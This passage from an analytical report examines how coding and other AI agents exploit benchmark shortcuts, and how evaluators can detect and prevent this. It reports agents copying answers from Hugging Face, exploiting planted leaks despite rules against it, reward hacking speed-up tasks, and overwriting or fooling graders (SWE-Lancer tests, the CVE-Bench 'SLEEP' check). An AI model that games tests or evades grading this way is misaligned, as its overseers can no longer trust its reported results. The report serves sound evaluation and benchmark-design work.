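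This simple interval breaks down in very small groups. SWE-bench Multilingual has 12 tasks in C++, and if an agent solves none of them, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The 95% Wilson interval is 0% to 24% for 0 of 12 tasks. For 18 of 60, it is 19.9% to 42.5%, which is close to the interval from the simpler normal approximation.

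Now suppose that a change to an agent lowers its true pass rate on Go tasks from 30% to 22%. An evaluator runs the old agent on 60 Go tasks and the new agent on 60 others. The difference between their scores has a standard error of 8.0 points, as large as the loss itself. The evaluator will find a statistically significant loss only about one time in six. Almost as often, the worse agent will get the higher score. To detect the loss 80% of the time at the usual 5% level, each agent needs

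n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.22 × 0.78) / 0.08² ≈ 468 tasks

No single language in SWE-bench Multilingual has more than 44.

Running both agents on the same tasks reduces this number, often by a lot. Much of the noise comes from the choice of tasks, since one sample of 60 may happen to contain more easy ones than another. If both agents attempt the same tasks, this affects them equally. Tasks that both solve or both fail then drop out of the comparison, and only the disagreements count. Let b be the share of tasks that only the old agent solves and c the share that only the new agent solves. The loss is b − c, and the number of tasks needed is about

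n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (b + c − (b − c)²) / (b − c)²

The loss is 8 points in every row of this table, but the number of tasks depends on how often the agents disagree:

| Only the old agent solves | Only the new agent solves | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 23.4% (results unrelated) | 15.4% | about 470 |
| 14% | 6% | about 240 |
| 10% | 2% | about 140 |
| 8% | 0% | about 90 |

Two versions of the same agent usually solve many of the same tasks, so the lower rows are more realistic for a small change to a scaffold. Even 90 tasks is more than most benchmarks have in one language, so a sensible first step is to pool the languages. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks, none of them in Python. With all 300, an evaluator has a good chance of detecting an 8-point loss if the two agents' results differ on at most a quarter of the tasks.

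Some disagreements are due to chance alone, which *SWE-rebench* (2025) lists among the main problems in testing coding agents. Averaging several attempts per task removes much of this variation. In their audit of LiveMathematicianBench, Zeng and colleagues made four attempts at each question and paired the results by question. For the 60 questions without the always-correct option, their interval for a gain was about ±5 points. Comparing single-attempt scores from two separate sets of 60 questions would have given an interval of about ±17 points.

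Testing more groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. An evaluator who tests nine languages at the 5% level will find at least one "significant" difference about 37% of the time even if the change did nothing, assuming the results are independent. Dividing the 5% by nine solves this but requires about two thirds more tasks. An evaluator who names the suspicious group before looking at the results needs fewer tasks.

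The groups also have to separate tasks where the shortcut works from tasks where it doesn't. All SWE-bench Verified tasks are in Python, so an evaluator can't group them by language but can compare the Django tasks with the rest. A heuristic that depends on where a project keeps its tests will work across several languages and projects, so it may not stand out in either grouping. Even when a group does stand out, the cause may be memorization or difficulty, so the evaluator still needs the comparison of gains from the previous section.

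### Rewritten tasks

If an agent relies on some regularity, removing it should lower the agent's score. In a rewriting test, the evaluator changes how the tasks look while keeping the problem and the grader the same, then runs the agent on both versions.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RepoMirage*, did this with SWE-bench Verified. They had noticed how little of a project the agents read. In 53.8% of the tasks that GPT-5 solved, it opened only one file, and in 88.0% it opened at most three. To find out whether agents could also cope when the relevant information was more spread out, they made three changes to the projects:

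- They replaced direct imports with a chain of four intermediate files, so the import line no longer reveals where the code comes from.
- They renamed the file that needs fixing, put a folder with its old name in its place that passes requests on to it, and added fake files that look similar.
- They moved constants out of the code into separate data files.

The programs still behaved as before, and the issue and the grader stayed the same. All eight models ran in mini-SWE-agent:

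| Model | Original | Rewritten | Change in points | Files read, original | Files read, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 78.2% | 65.4% | −12.8 | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.2% | 63.2% | −12.0 | 2.2 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.6% | 54.4% | −16.2 | 17.3 | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.0% | 52.0% | −18.0 | 4.7 | 14.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 69.2% | 42.6% | −26.6 | 4.7 | 26.9 |
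| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 67.8% | 53.4% | −14.4 | 2.5 | 11.9 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 49.0% | −16.0 | 2.8 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.4% | 18.2% | −20.2 | 1.7 | 7.1 |

On average, the pass rate fell from 66.8% to 49.8%. The drops are much larger than the noise on 500 tasks. Li and colleagues conclude that success on SWE-bench Verified doesn't reliably show that an agent can reason across a whole project.

That conclusion seems fair, but it doesn't mean the agents were using a shortcut. The rewritten projects are harder to work on, and they would slow down a human engineer too. Few real projects route every import through four files or keep decoys next to the real code. In an ordinary project, a file's name is good evidence of what it contains, so using it is part of the skill. Gemini 3.1 Pro already read 17 files per task in the original version and still lost 16.2 points, so reading too little can't be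 the only cause of its drop.

Li and colleagues also turned their changes into new tasks, such as restoring a missing link in one of the import chains. The average score on this second set was 25.3%. They compare this with the 66.8%, but most of the tasks in the second set are different, so the gap doesn't measure how much ability the agents lost. In a more informative follow-up experiment, they gave GPT-5 a summary of how they had rearranged the project, and its success at restoring the missing links rose from 11.1% to 81.9%. Apparently, much of the difficulty was in working out an unusual layout.

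Scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points on the disguised projects that Chen and colleagues built, but here too the rewriting may have added difficulty. Their method does have useful safeguards. After reordering or rewriting code, they kept a version only if every test that had passed still passed and the tests for the bug still failed. People also checked 100 samples of each kind of change. A random seed determines the new names, so an evaluator can disguise the projects differently for every run, and a model can't have memorised the new version.

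The added difficulty should also lower a baseline agent's score, so an evaluator can allow for most of it by running a baseline on both the original and rewritten tasks. In a made-up example, the baseline falls from 40% to 32% on the rewritten tasks, while an evolved agent falls from 50% to 34%. The evolved agent's lead shrinks from 10 points to 2, so about 8 points of it depended on something the rewriting removed.

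Small, targeted changes give the clearest answers. The evolved agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine study recognises test files by names such as "tests/". To measure how much this rule helps, an evaluator could rename that folder in every project, adjust the settings so that the tests still run, and compare the agent with and without the rule. Disguising a Django project by rewriting it can't easily reveal how an agent depends on Python, because the project is still in Python and translating it into Go would be an enormous job. Translation is practical for short exercises, as Sharma and colleagues showed with unusual programming languages.

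### Planted shortcuts

On a real benchmark, evaluators rarely know for certain whether a shortcut exists. They can get around this by building tasks with a shortcut of their own and recording which agents take it. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, gave agents tables of data and asked them to write a program that predicts one column from the others. The agent repeatedly edits its program and scores it on a public test set until its time runs out. A second test set, which the agent never sees, lacks the shortcut. There are three kinds of task:

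- In entity overlap, each row belongs to something like a user or a device, which shifts the answer by a fixed amount. The same devices appear in the training data and the public test, so a program can look up each device's average instead of predicting. The hidden test has new devices.
- In near-duplicates, every row in the public test has close copies in the training data with exactly the same answer. The hidden test has none.
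- In the no-signal task, the answers are coin flips. An honest program can't be expected to beat 50%, and the right response is to report that there is nothing to learn.

Prasad and colleagues ran each agent 180 times, using three sizes of data set and two sets of instructions, with ten repetitions of each combination. In one set of instructions they asked only for the best public score, and in the other they added a rule against exploiting leaks, duplicates and overlapping entities. They then used two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to judge from the code, the logs and both scores whether the agent had exploited a shortcut.

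| Model | Without the rule | With the rule | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% | −5.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% | −8.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% | −5.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% | −7.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% | −24.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% | +8.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% | +0.6 |
| All | 60.2% | 54.0% | −6.2 |

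Kimi K2.5's low exploitation rate is misleading because the model logged no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the runs where it did log experiments, the rate was 46.8%. Exploitation also varied widely with the type of bait. Agents exploited it in 82.5% of runs with overlapping entities, 72.5% of runs with near-duplicates, and 16.3% of no-signal runs.

In the runs without the rule, an agent that looks up each device's average to maximise the public score has arguably done what it was asked to do. The lookup would even be good practice if the same devices were going to appear again when the finished program was used. The runs with the rule are a fairer test because the agent has been told that such gains don't count, and the average across those runs was still 54.0%.

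The judges saw the hidden scores, so those scores can't independently confirm the verdicts, but they do show the size of the effect. In the no-signal task, where the score is accuracy, the median gap between the public and hidden scores was 25 points in the runs the judges flagged and 0.5 points in the others. The judges agreed on 93.6% of runs overall, but least often on the no-signal task, where one flagged 11.7% of the runs and the other 21.0%.

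These tasks are a lot like agent evolution because a model keeps revising a program to raise a score it can see, although they involve neither programming languages nor a benchmark's task mix. This suggests that a model proposing changes to a scaffold may well propose tricks even if its instructions forbid them. The Darwin Gödel Machine's search did add a Python-specific rule despite a warning against repository-specific details.

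High rates of shortcut use on planted tasks don't show that any particular benchmark contains a shortcut, or that an agent's score on it is too high. Evaluators can also use planted tasks to check the detection methods. For instance, an evaluator could add a comment that names the faulty file to every Python task in a mixed benchmark and to no others, then let an automated search evolve an agent on it. If the agent learns to look for the comment, the evaluator knows what the shortcut is and can find out which of the other tests would have caught it.

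### Reading the code and the logs

Reading a scaffold's code is the most direct way to find language-specific heuristics. The reviewer looks for places where the scaffold treats some tasks differently from others, such as file endings, fixed folder names, parsers, the names of test programs, and prompt examples that resemble benchmark tasks, then works out what happens to a task that doesn't fit. For example, SWE-agent's syntax check doesn't run on a Go file, and Agentless may find no files to consider. Knowing which tasks the developers worked with also helps, since *SWE-rebench* observes that developers often tune scaffolds on subsets of SWE-bench.

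Logs show which of the options in its scaffold's code an agent actually used. For example, they may reveal that an agent called a Python-only search tool in 90% of its Python runs and never got a useful result from it in Rust, or that it wrote its Rust edits with Python scripts. Logs also reveal behavior that nobody built into the scaffold. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks, and used language models to help read the logs for four of the benchmarks. They found that some agents had looked up the benchmark on Hugging Face and copied the answer instead of solving the task. Others did harmful things that a pass rate doesn't measure, such as paying for a flight with the wrong credit card.

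The logs also revealed a data leak in one of the τ-bench scaffolds. By then, Kapoor and colleagues had spent a good deal of money on runs with this scaffold, which they had to exclude from their analysis. Reading a few dozen logs before the full run would probably have saved money.

Agents often describe their shortcuts in their logs. Prasad and colleagues had another model read the logs of runs that both judges had flagged. For six of the seven agents, at least 88.4% of these logs contained signs that the agent had recognised the problem, for example by naming the shortcut. Searching the logs therefore works well when the model chooses the shortcut itself. It works less well when the shortcut is in the scaffold, because the model may just follow an instruction that it has no reason to question.

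Instructions that exploit a shortcut are hard to spot because they look like good advice. Zeng and colleagues condensed the evolved prompts and skills from their audit into short rules. The rule for DocVQA tells the agent to copy the shortest piece of text exactly as the document prints it. The rule for ALFWorld tells it to check open surfaces in order before opening cupboards, and never to return to an empty place. A reader can't tell from the wording that the DocVQA rule mainly satisfies a grader that demands an almost exact match, while the ALFWorld rule makes the agent better at finding things.

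Advice like this can make answers worse. The rule for SearchQA says to write only the shortest answer, without explanations in brackets. It raised GPT-5.4 nano's score by 8.9 points under the released grader, but lowered it by 2.0 points when Zeng and colleagues graded the answers on their meaning. A model that would otherwise have written "George Calvert (the 1st Lord Baltimore)" sometimes kept only the wrong part.

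A reviewer has to read the grader alongside the scaffold to see whether an instruction would still help if the grader accepted every correct answer. A Python-specific syntax check poses a different problem. Reviewers will rightly approve of it because it prevents real mistakes. They can see from the code that it covers only Python, but not whether it raises the benchmark score by half a point or by five.

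### Which test to run first

The 21,730 attempts by Kapoor and colleagues cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. That average includes some cheap models and short tasks, so attempts by a leading model at real software issues will often cost more. As a rough guide, though, one agent's run on 300 tasks costs about $550. For an evaluator who wants to know whether a reported gain is a shortcut, a reasonable order from cheapest to most expensive is:

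1. Sort the existing results into groups and add intervals. This needs no new runs, only the result for each task.
2. Grade an agent that does nothing and one that outputs everything it can. Neither needs a language model.
3. Read the scaffold, the grader and a sample of logs. This mostly costs a reviewer's time, and it usually produces the list of suspicious parts that the later tests need.
4. Rescore the saved answers with a repaired grader, if the reviewer has found a fault in it.
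5. Run the agent with part of the input missing, for about $550.
6. Remove the suspicious part, or add it alone to the baseline as in the one-sentence test, and run both agents on the same tasks in several languages. One attempt per task costs about $1,100, and four attempts cost about $4,400.
7. Rewrite the tasks and run both agents on the old and new versions. With four attempts per task, this costs about $8,800, plus the work of making sure that the rewritten tasks are still sound.
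8. Build tasks with planted shortcuts. This makes sense mainly for a team that will use the same models or the same search method many times, because it takes the most work and says nothing directly about the gain in question.

An evaluator can often stop early. The second step was enough to expose the problem in τ-bench. An evaluator will usually find a Python-only tool in the third step, but will need the sixth to measure how much it inflates the score.

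## How should evaluators design a benchmark so that shortcuts do not pay?

An evaluator has to repeat most of the previous section's tests for every new agent. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmark developers should prevent shortcuts, because designing one benchmark without them is much easier than checking every agent. They think prevention matters more for agents than for models, because a developer can program knowledge of the test tasks directly into an agent's scaffold. Many agent benchmarks have only a few hundred tasks, so in principle an agent that only looks up stored answers could score 100%.

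### Start with the claim

The right design depends on what the score is supposed to show. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish four levels of generality. The more general the claim, the more the held-out tasks must differ from the tasks developers can see. The last column adds coding examples to their scheme.

| Level | What to hold out | Benchmarks that do so | Example of a claim about coding |
|---|---|---|---|
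| Distribution-specific | more tasks from the same source | 1 of 1 | fixes bugs in these 12 Python projects |
| Task-specific | tasks of the same type from a different source | 3 of 6 | resolves issues in any Python project |
| Domain-general | new types of task | 1 of 8 | can program |
| General-purpose | whole domains | 0 of 2 | can do any work on a computer |

Kapoor and colleagues found that only 5 of the 17 benchmarks had suitable held-out tasks or developers who planned to add them. Seven had neither held-out tasks nor plans for any. These counts are approximate because it was often unclear which level the developers had in mind, so the researchers had to guess. This ambiguity is itself a problem, because nobody can choose suitable held-out tasks without knowing the intended level.

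If a company sells an agent for Python work, the evaluator needs Python tasks that the agent's developers haven't seen, preferably from projects they haven't seen either, so that a trick that works only on Django doesn't pass. If the company sells the agent for resolving issues in any language, the test also needs unseen languages. If the company claims the agent can program, the test also needs unseen types of work, such as writing missing methods, because the models that Shibaev and colleagues tested had improved at resolving issues but at hardly anything else.

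Holding out a language is easy for someone who runs an automated search, since they can leave Go and Rust out of it. It is harder with another company's finished agent, because the evaluator doesn't know which languages its developers used. The evaluator then needs secret tasks in many languages. Developers may still prepare for every common language, but that would be good, because users would get an agent that works in all of them.

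For task-specific benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues also want the held-out tasks to reflect likely changes over time. In WebArena, such changes could expose STeP's reliance on fixed web addresses. A coding benchmark might include a project that has moved its tests to another folder or switched to a new test program. The evaluator has to keep these changes secret too, or developers will adapt their agents to them.

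### Choosing the weights

When a benchmark covers several languages, its overall pass rate is a weighted average, so the developers' choice of weights can determine whether a trick raises the score. Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks in each of six languages, including Python, and the fictional trick from earlier raises the pass rate by 8 points in Python and lowers it by 4 in every other language. With equal weights, the trick changes the overall score by (8 − 5 × 4)/6 = −2.0 points. If Python gets a weight of 40% because that is its share of real use, the trick raises the score by 0.8 points on the same runs.

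Either weighting reflects a choice about what to measure. Equal weights suit a claim that an agent works in whichever of the six languages a user needs, while weights by use suit a claim about the average user. Equal weights also depend on how the developers group the languages. If they split a combined JavaScript and TypeScript group in two, the pair counts twice as much relative to any other language.

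Weighting tasks by how much people currently use agents for them can perpetuate agents' weaknesses. If agents are bad at Rust, few people will use them for Rust, so Rust will get a low weight and developers will have little reason to improve agents' performance in it. The share of work that people would like to give to an agent is a better basis for the weights, but harder to measure.

Most benchmarks count every task equally, so a language's weight depends on how many tasks the developers could collect. In Longtail-SWE, for example, Julia has 27 tasks and Kotlin has 12, so Julia counts more than twice as much, although Kotlin is probably more widely used.

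A benchmark can avoid forcing one choice on everyone by publishing a profile, meaning the pass rate and number of tasks for each language, next to the average. Readers can then apply their own weights. From the profile that Dobrovolskii and colleagues published for Longtail-SWE, one can work out how two models compare under different weightings:

| Weighting | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
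| Every task counts equally | 78.4% | 75.7% |
| All 13 languages count equally | 77.6% | 75.3% |
| Only Dart, Kotlin and Swift, equally | 63.3% | 74.1% |

GPT-6.1 Sol leads overall, but a team that builds mobile apps, where these three languages are common, might prefer the older model. This difference isn't evidence for or against shortcuts, since both models had the same kind of scaffold. It is also weak evidence about the models, because the last row covers only 39 tasks and the difference has a standard error of up to 10 points. But it shows that a ranking can depend on how the benchmark weights its tasks.

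Weighting can also reduce precision. With a 40% weight for Python and 12% for each of the other five languages, the 300 tasks give an average about as precise as one from 216 equally weighted tasks. The developers could avoid this loss by collecting 120 Python tasks and 36 in each other language, but then the profile would be less precise for those five languages. They would need more tasks to avoid losing precision in either the average or the profile.

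### What wide coverage costs

Longtail-SWE, from November 2026, shows how much work this takes. Dobrovolskii and colleagues started with 3,261 candidates, each a real issue with its fix. They kept 202 of them (6.2%), from 129 repositories. The stricter procedure of SWE-rebench V2, which discards tasks with unclear descriptions or unsuitable tests, would have left 68 tasks, or about five per language.

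They got more by repairing faulty tasks instead of discarding them:

1. One model tries to solve the task.
2. A second model reads the attempt, the description, the tests and the original fix, and decides whether a failure was the solver's fault or the task's.
3. If the task is at fault, a third model changes the tests or adds a clarification to the description, without revealing the original fix.
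4. The software checks that the tests still fail before the original fix and pass after it.
5. The cycle repeats until three different judge models have accepted the task.

The tasks they later selected as difficult enough had needed an average of 4.2 rounds of repair. On 63 tasks where only the tests had changed, the same saved solutions from Claude Opus 5.5 passed 29.1% of the time before the repairs and 67.2% afterwards. Most of the increase probably came from repairing tests that had rejected correct solutions, though the comparison can't show that every newly accepted solution is correct.

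The repairs may favour GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi K3, which served as judges and later took the finished test. The clarified descriptions might suit how these models interpret tasks. Dobrovolskii and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to study it. The judges were also rather strict. In a check against human verdicts on 65 tasks, they caught 49 of the 51 faulty ones but rejected 7 of the 14 sound ones.

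Even so, each language has only 12 to 27 tasks. In an example in the previous section, an evaluator needed about 140 tasks to detect an 8-point loss. Covering 13 languages at that size would take 1,820 tasks, which developers would have to select from about 29,000 candidates at the same yield. Running one agent once on all 1,820 tasks would cost roughly $3,300 at the average price per attempt in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. Building the benchmark would therefore probably be harder than running it, and some rare languages may not have enough issues.

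Developers on a limited budget can reasonably accept imprecise scores for each language, but they have less reason to test only one language. A benchmark of 140 tasks spread over 13 languages can detect a general drop in performance outside Python about as well as 140 Go tasks can detect a drop in Go. The developers have to set up 13 sets of tools instead of one, but they don't need 13 times as many tasks.

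Developers can still game a broad mix of languages by writing a separate trick for each one. But when 13 languages have equal weight, a trick that adds 8 points in one language raises the average by only 0.6 points, so developers need a trick for every language to gain the full 8. If the tricks are useful tools, the agent has become better in all 13 languages, and if they exploit faults in the tests, the developers had to find a fault in each language.

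Regularities that all the tasks share are a more serious problem. Aider Polyglot covers six languages, but all its exercises come with informative tests, and an automated search produced a scaffold that relies on those tests. Adding languages won't help against such a scaffold. The benchmark needs some tasks without useful tests. More generally, it should vary every feature that the claimed ability is not supposed to depend on.

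### What the optimiser may see

Evaluators can also limit what a search sees, because it can fit an agent to a benchmark only through the information it gets. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a search with separate public and private scores. The system, AIDE², evolves an agent that improves code for tasks such as training a machine-learning model. The agent sees only the public score while it works. When its budget runs out, it chooses one solution, which the system scores on private data. The agent's grade is its average private score across all the tasks. Another agent proposes changes to the first agent's code, and the system keeps a change only if the grade rises.

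An agent that overfits to the public score gets a poor grade. Every version also gets the same budget per task, so a version can't raise its grade just by using more. Over 8 days, the system tried 99 changes and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco AI, the company behind the study, scored 0.749 with the hand-built agent it uses in production.

The private data still guided the search, so a high grade doesn't prove that the agent is better in general. Luck also inflates the winning grade. If 99 equally good agents each get a grade with a standard error of 1 point, the best grade will be about 2.5 points too high on average. Srikanth and colleagues therefore based the final measurement on four outside benchmarks that had played no part in the search. One task, improving the forecasts of a physics-based weather model, was unlike any in the search. The final agent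 did at least as well as the hand-built one on all four benchmarks.

The agent also became less likely to reward hack, meaning to get a high score without the intended benefit. On 38 held-out cases, it had to make small programs for graphics processors faster, and the researchers checked whether the speed-up survived when they put the program into a real training run. They counted reward hacking in 21 cases (55%) for the starting agent and 12 (32%) for the final one, a drop of about two standard errors. The hand-built agent's rate was 39%, only three cases more than the final agent's, so that difference could easily be chance.

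These results are encouraging, but they don't show that separating the scores caused the improvement. The study has no comparison run in which the agent could see its grade. The mix of tasks in the search may also have helped, since Srikanth and colleagues chose three different kinds of task to favour general changes over tricks. The evidence also comes from research tasks, not from a comparison of programming languages.

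Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) ran such a comparison in *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?*, though with simulated robots. One model controlled the robot throughout. Over five rounds, a second model, the learner, studied the first model's attempts and wrote a library of reusable code and advice for it. In one setting, the learner saw only whether each attempt had succeeded, while in the other it also saw more detailed scores and the program that decides success.

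In 16 of the 25 tasks, the success criteria didn't match the instruction, usually because they asked for more. In one task, the robot has to press a blue button exactly twice, between two groups of presses on a red button, but the instruction never mentions this. Huang and colleagues rewrote the criteria for these 16 tasks to check only what the instruction asks, then judged the same attempts by both versions:

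| What the learner saw | Original criteria | Rewritten criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure only | 27.8% | 47.2% |
| The original criteria as well | 51.6% | 45.0% |

When agents read the criteria, their success rate rose by 23.8 points under those criteria but did not change under the rewritten ones. The 95% interval for the difference between these two effects is wide, from 4.7 to 54.4 points, because there were only 16 tasks. Huang and colleagues also rewrote the criteria themselves, though they checked by hand every attempt whose verdict changed.

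Better criteria alone didn't prevent the fitting. On ten of the tasks, a learner that read the rewritten criteria produced a library that succeeded in 65.0% of attempts under those criteria but only 13.5% under the original ones. Some of this drop is expected, since the original criteria include rules that this learner could not have known. On ten new tasks, the robot succeeded in 65 of 200 attempts without a library, 71 with the library from the learner that had read the original criteria, and 80 with the library from the success-only learner.

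Hiding the criteria made little difference on the nine tasks where they matched the instruction. The success-only learner reached 83.3% on these tasks and the other learner 80.6%. For a coding benchmark, this suggests that the task should state everything the tests require and that whoever tunes the agent should not see the tests. These rules won't stop every shortcut, so the grader must also be sound. For example, a search that receives only pass/fail results can still find that a grader rejects formulas.

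### Checking the tasks and the grader

Zhu and colleagues turned many such precautions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. According to *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a shorter account of the same work, it has 43 items. They fall into three parts:

- Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the skill in question. Developers should clear away everything left over from earlier tasks, keep the agent away from the answers, and write a program that solves each task to prove that it is possible.
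- Outcome validity means that the grader passes an attempt if and only if it really succeeded. Graders should accept different wordings of a right answer but reject a list of all possible answers. For code, people should check the tests and measure how much of the program the tests cover.
- Reporting covers what developers should publish, including the skill they mean to measure, known faults and their effect on scores, statistical uncertainty, and results for simple baselines.

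Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had shortcuts or impossible tasks, seven had graders that could give wrong verdicts, and all ten fell short on reporting. In SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, the tests were in a password-protected archive that the agent could overwrite without the password. An agent could interfere with the grader by replacing the tests with one that always passes, and score 100% without solving anything.

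They also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites. In one type of attack, the agent makes the site's database pause and learns from the delay. The grader checked only for the command "SLEEP" in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a request, whether or not the database paused. This fault alone inflated measured performance by 32.5 points.

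One recommendation is to freeze the environment when the benchmark comes out. OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, used live websites, and 13 of its 46 Chrome tasks broke when the sites changed. As a result, the benchmark understated one agent's performance on these tasks by 28 points. But freezing the environment also allowed STeP's fixed addresses to keep working. Developers can combine stability and change by freezing several versions of each site or project and keeping some of them secret for the final measurement.

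The checklist is better at preventing agents from earning credit without the intended skill than at preventing overly broad claims about what a score shows. A benchmark written entirely in Python could satisfy every item as long as its developers claimed only to measure Python ability. The developers can't stop a company from quoting the score as evidence of general coding ability, but a clear statement of scope would make the exaggeration easier to spot.

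### Two withdrawals and the case for audit trails

Even a benchmark that experts have checked can have serious faults. Three software engineers reviewed every task in SWE-bench Verified before its release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently. At least 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark) had faulty tests or descriptions. For instance, some tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. Memorization helps a model pass these faulty tests, because a model that remembers the fix knows the missing name.

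In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro. Five months later, it withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that one review found 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken and another found 249, so roughly 30% in each case. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 points of the 80.3% must come from broken ones, perhaps because tests were too weak or models had memorized solutions. SWE-bench Pro had these faults even though it covers several programming languages.

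*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each score should come with a record of how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the developers did about leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, it should have its own score. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published the results of both audits but not its verdict on each task, so others can't remove the broken tasks and recalculate the scores.

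One could argue that the field corrects itself, since both benchmarks lost credibility. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro in June, after finding that some models copied the solution from the project's history. Replacing the benchmark raised the score of OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points, which put it ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73.

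But correction can be slow. SWE-bench Verified was in use for 18 months before OpenAI gave it up, and companies chose tools by its scores in the meantime. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong discussion, an outsider describes auditing the whole benchmark, finding 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, and getting no reply after reporting it. Companies may also have competitive reasons to retire a benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* notes that a contaminated benchmark can make a company's rivals look better. The faults OpenAI found seem real, but it would be better if the decision about when to retire a benchmark didn't depend on a company that competes on it.

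OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately, although it says this takes a lot of resources. Private tasks are less likely to leak but hard to audit. An outsider was able to check SWE-bench Pro only because its tasks were public. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on an internal benchmark, Expert-SWE, without disclosing the tasks or how they were vetted. He wants internal benchmarks to have the same audit trail as public ones.

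A private benchmark can meet much of this demand without making all its tasks public. Its developers can let independent reviewers inspect everything in confidence, publish a sample, and release old tasks after replacing them. They can also publish a table that lists each task's language, type of work, review verdict, and which agents solved it. This table would show the task mix, which Ganhotra's list omits. A reader could then leave out the faulty tasks, weight the rest to match their own work, and see whether an agent's lead comes mostly from Python tasks.
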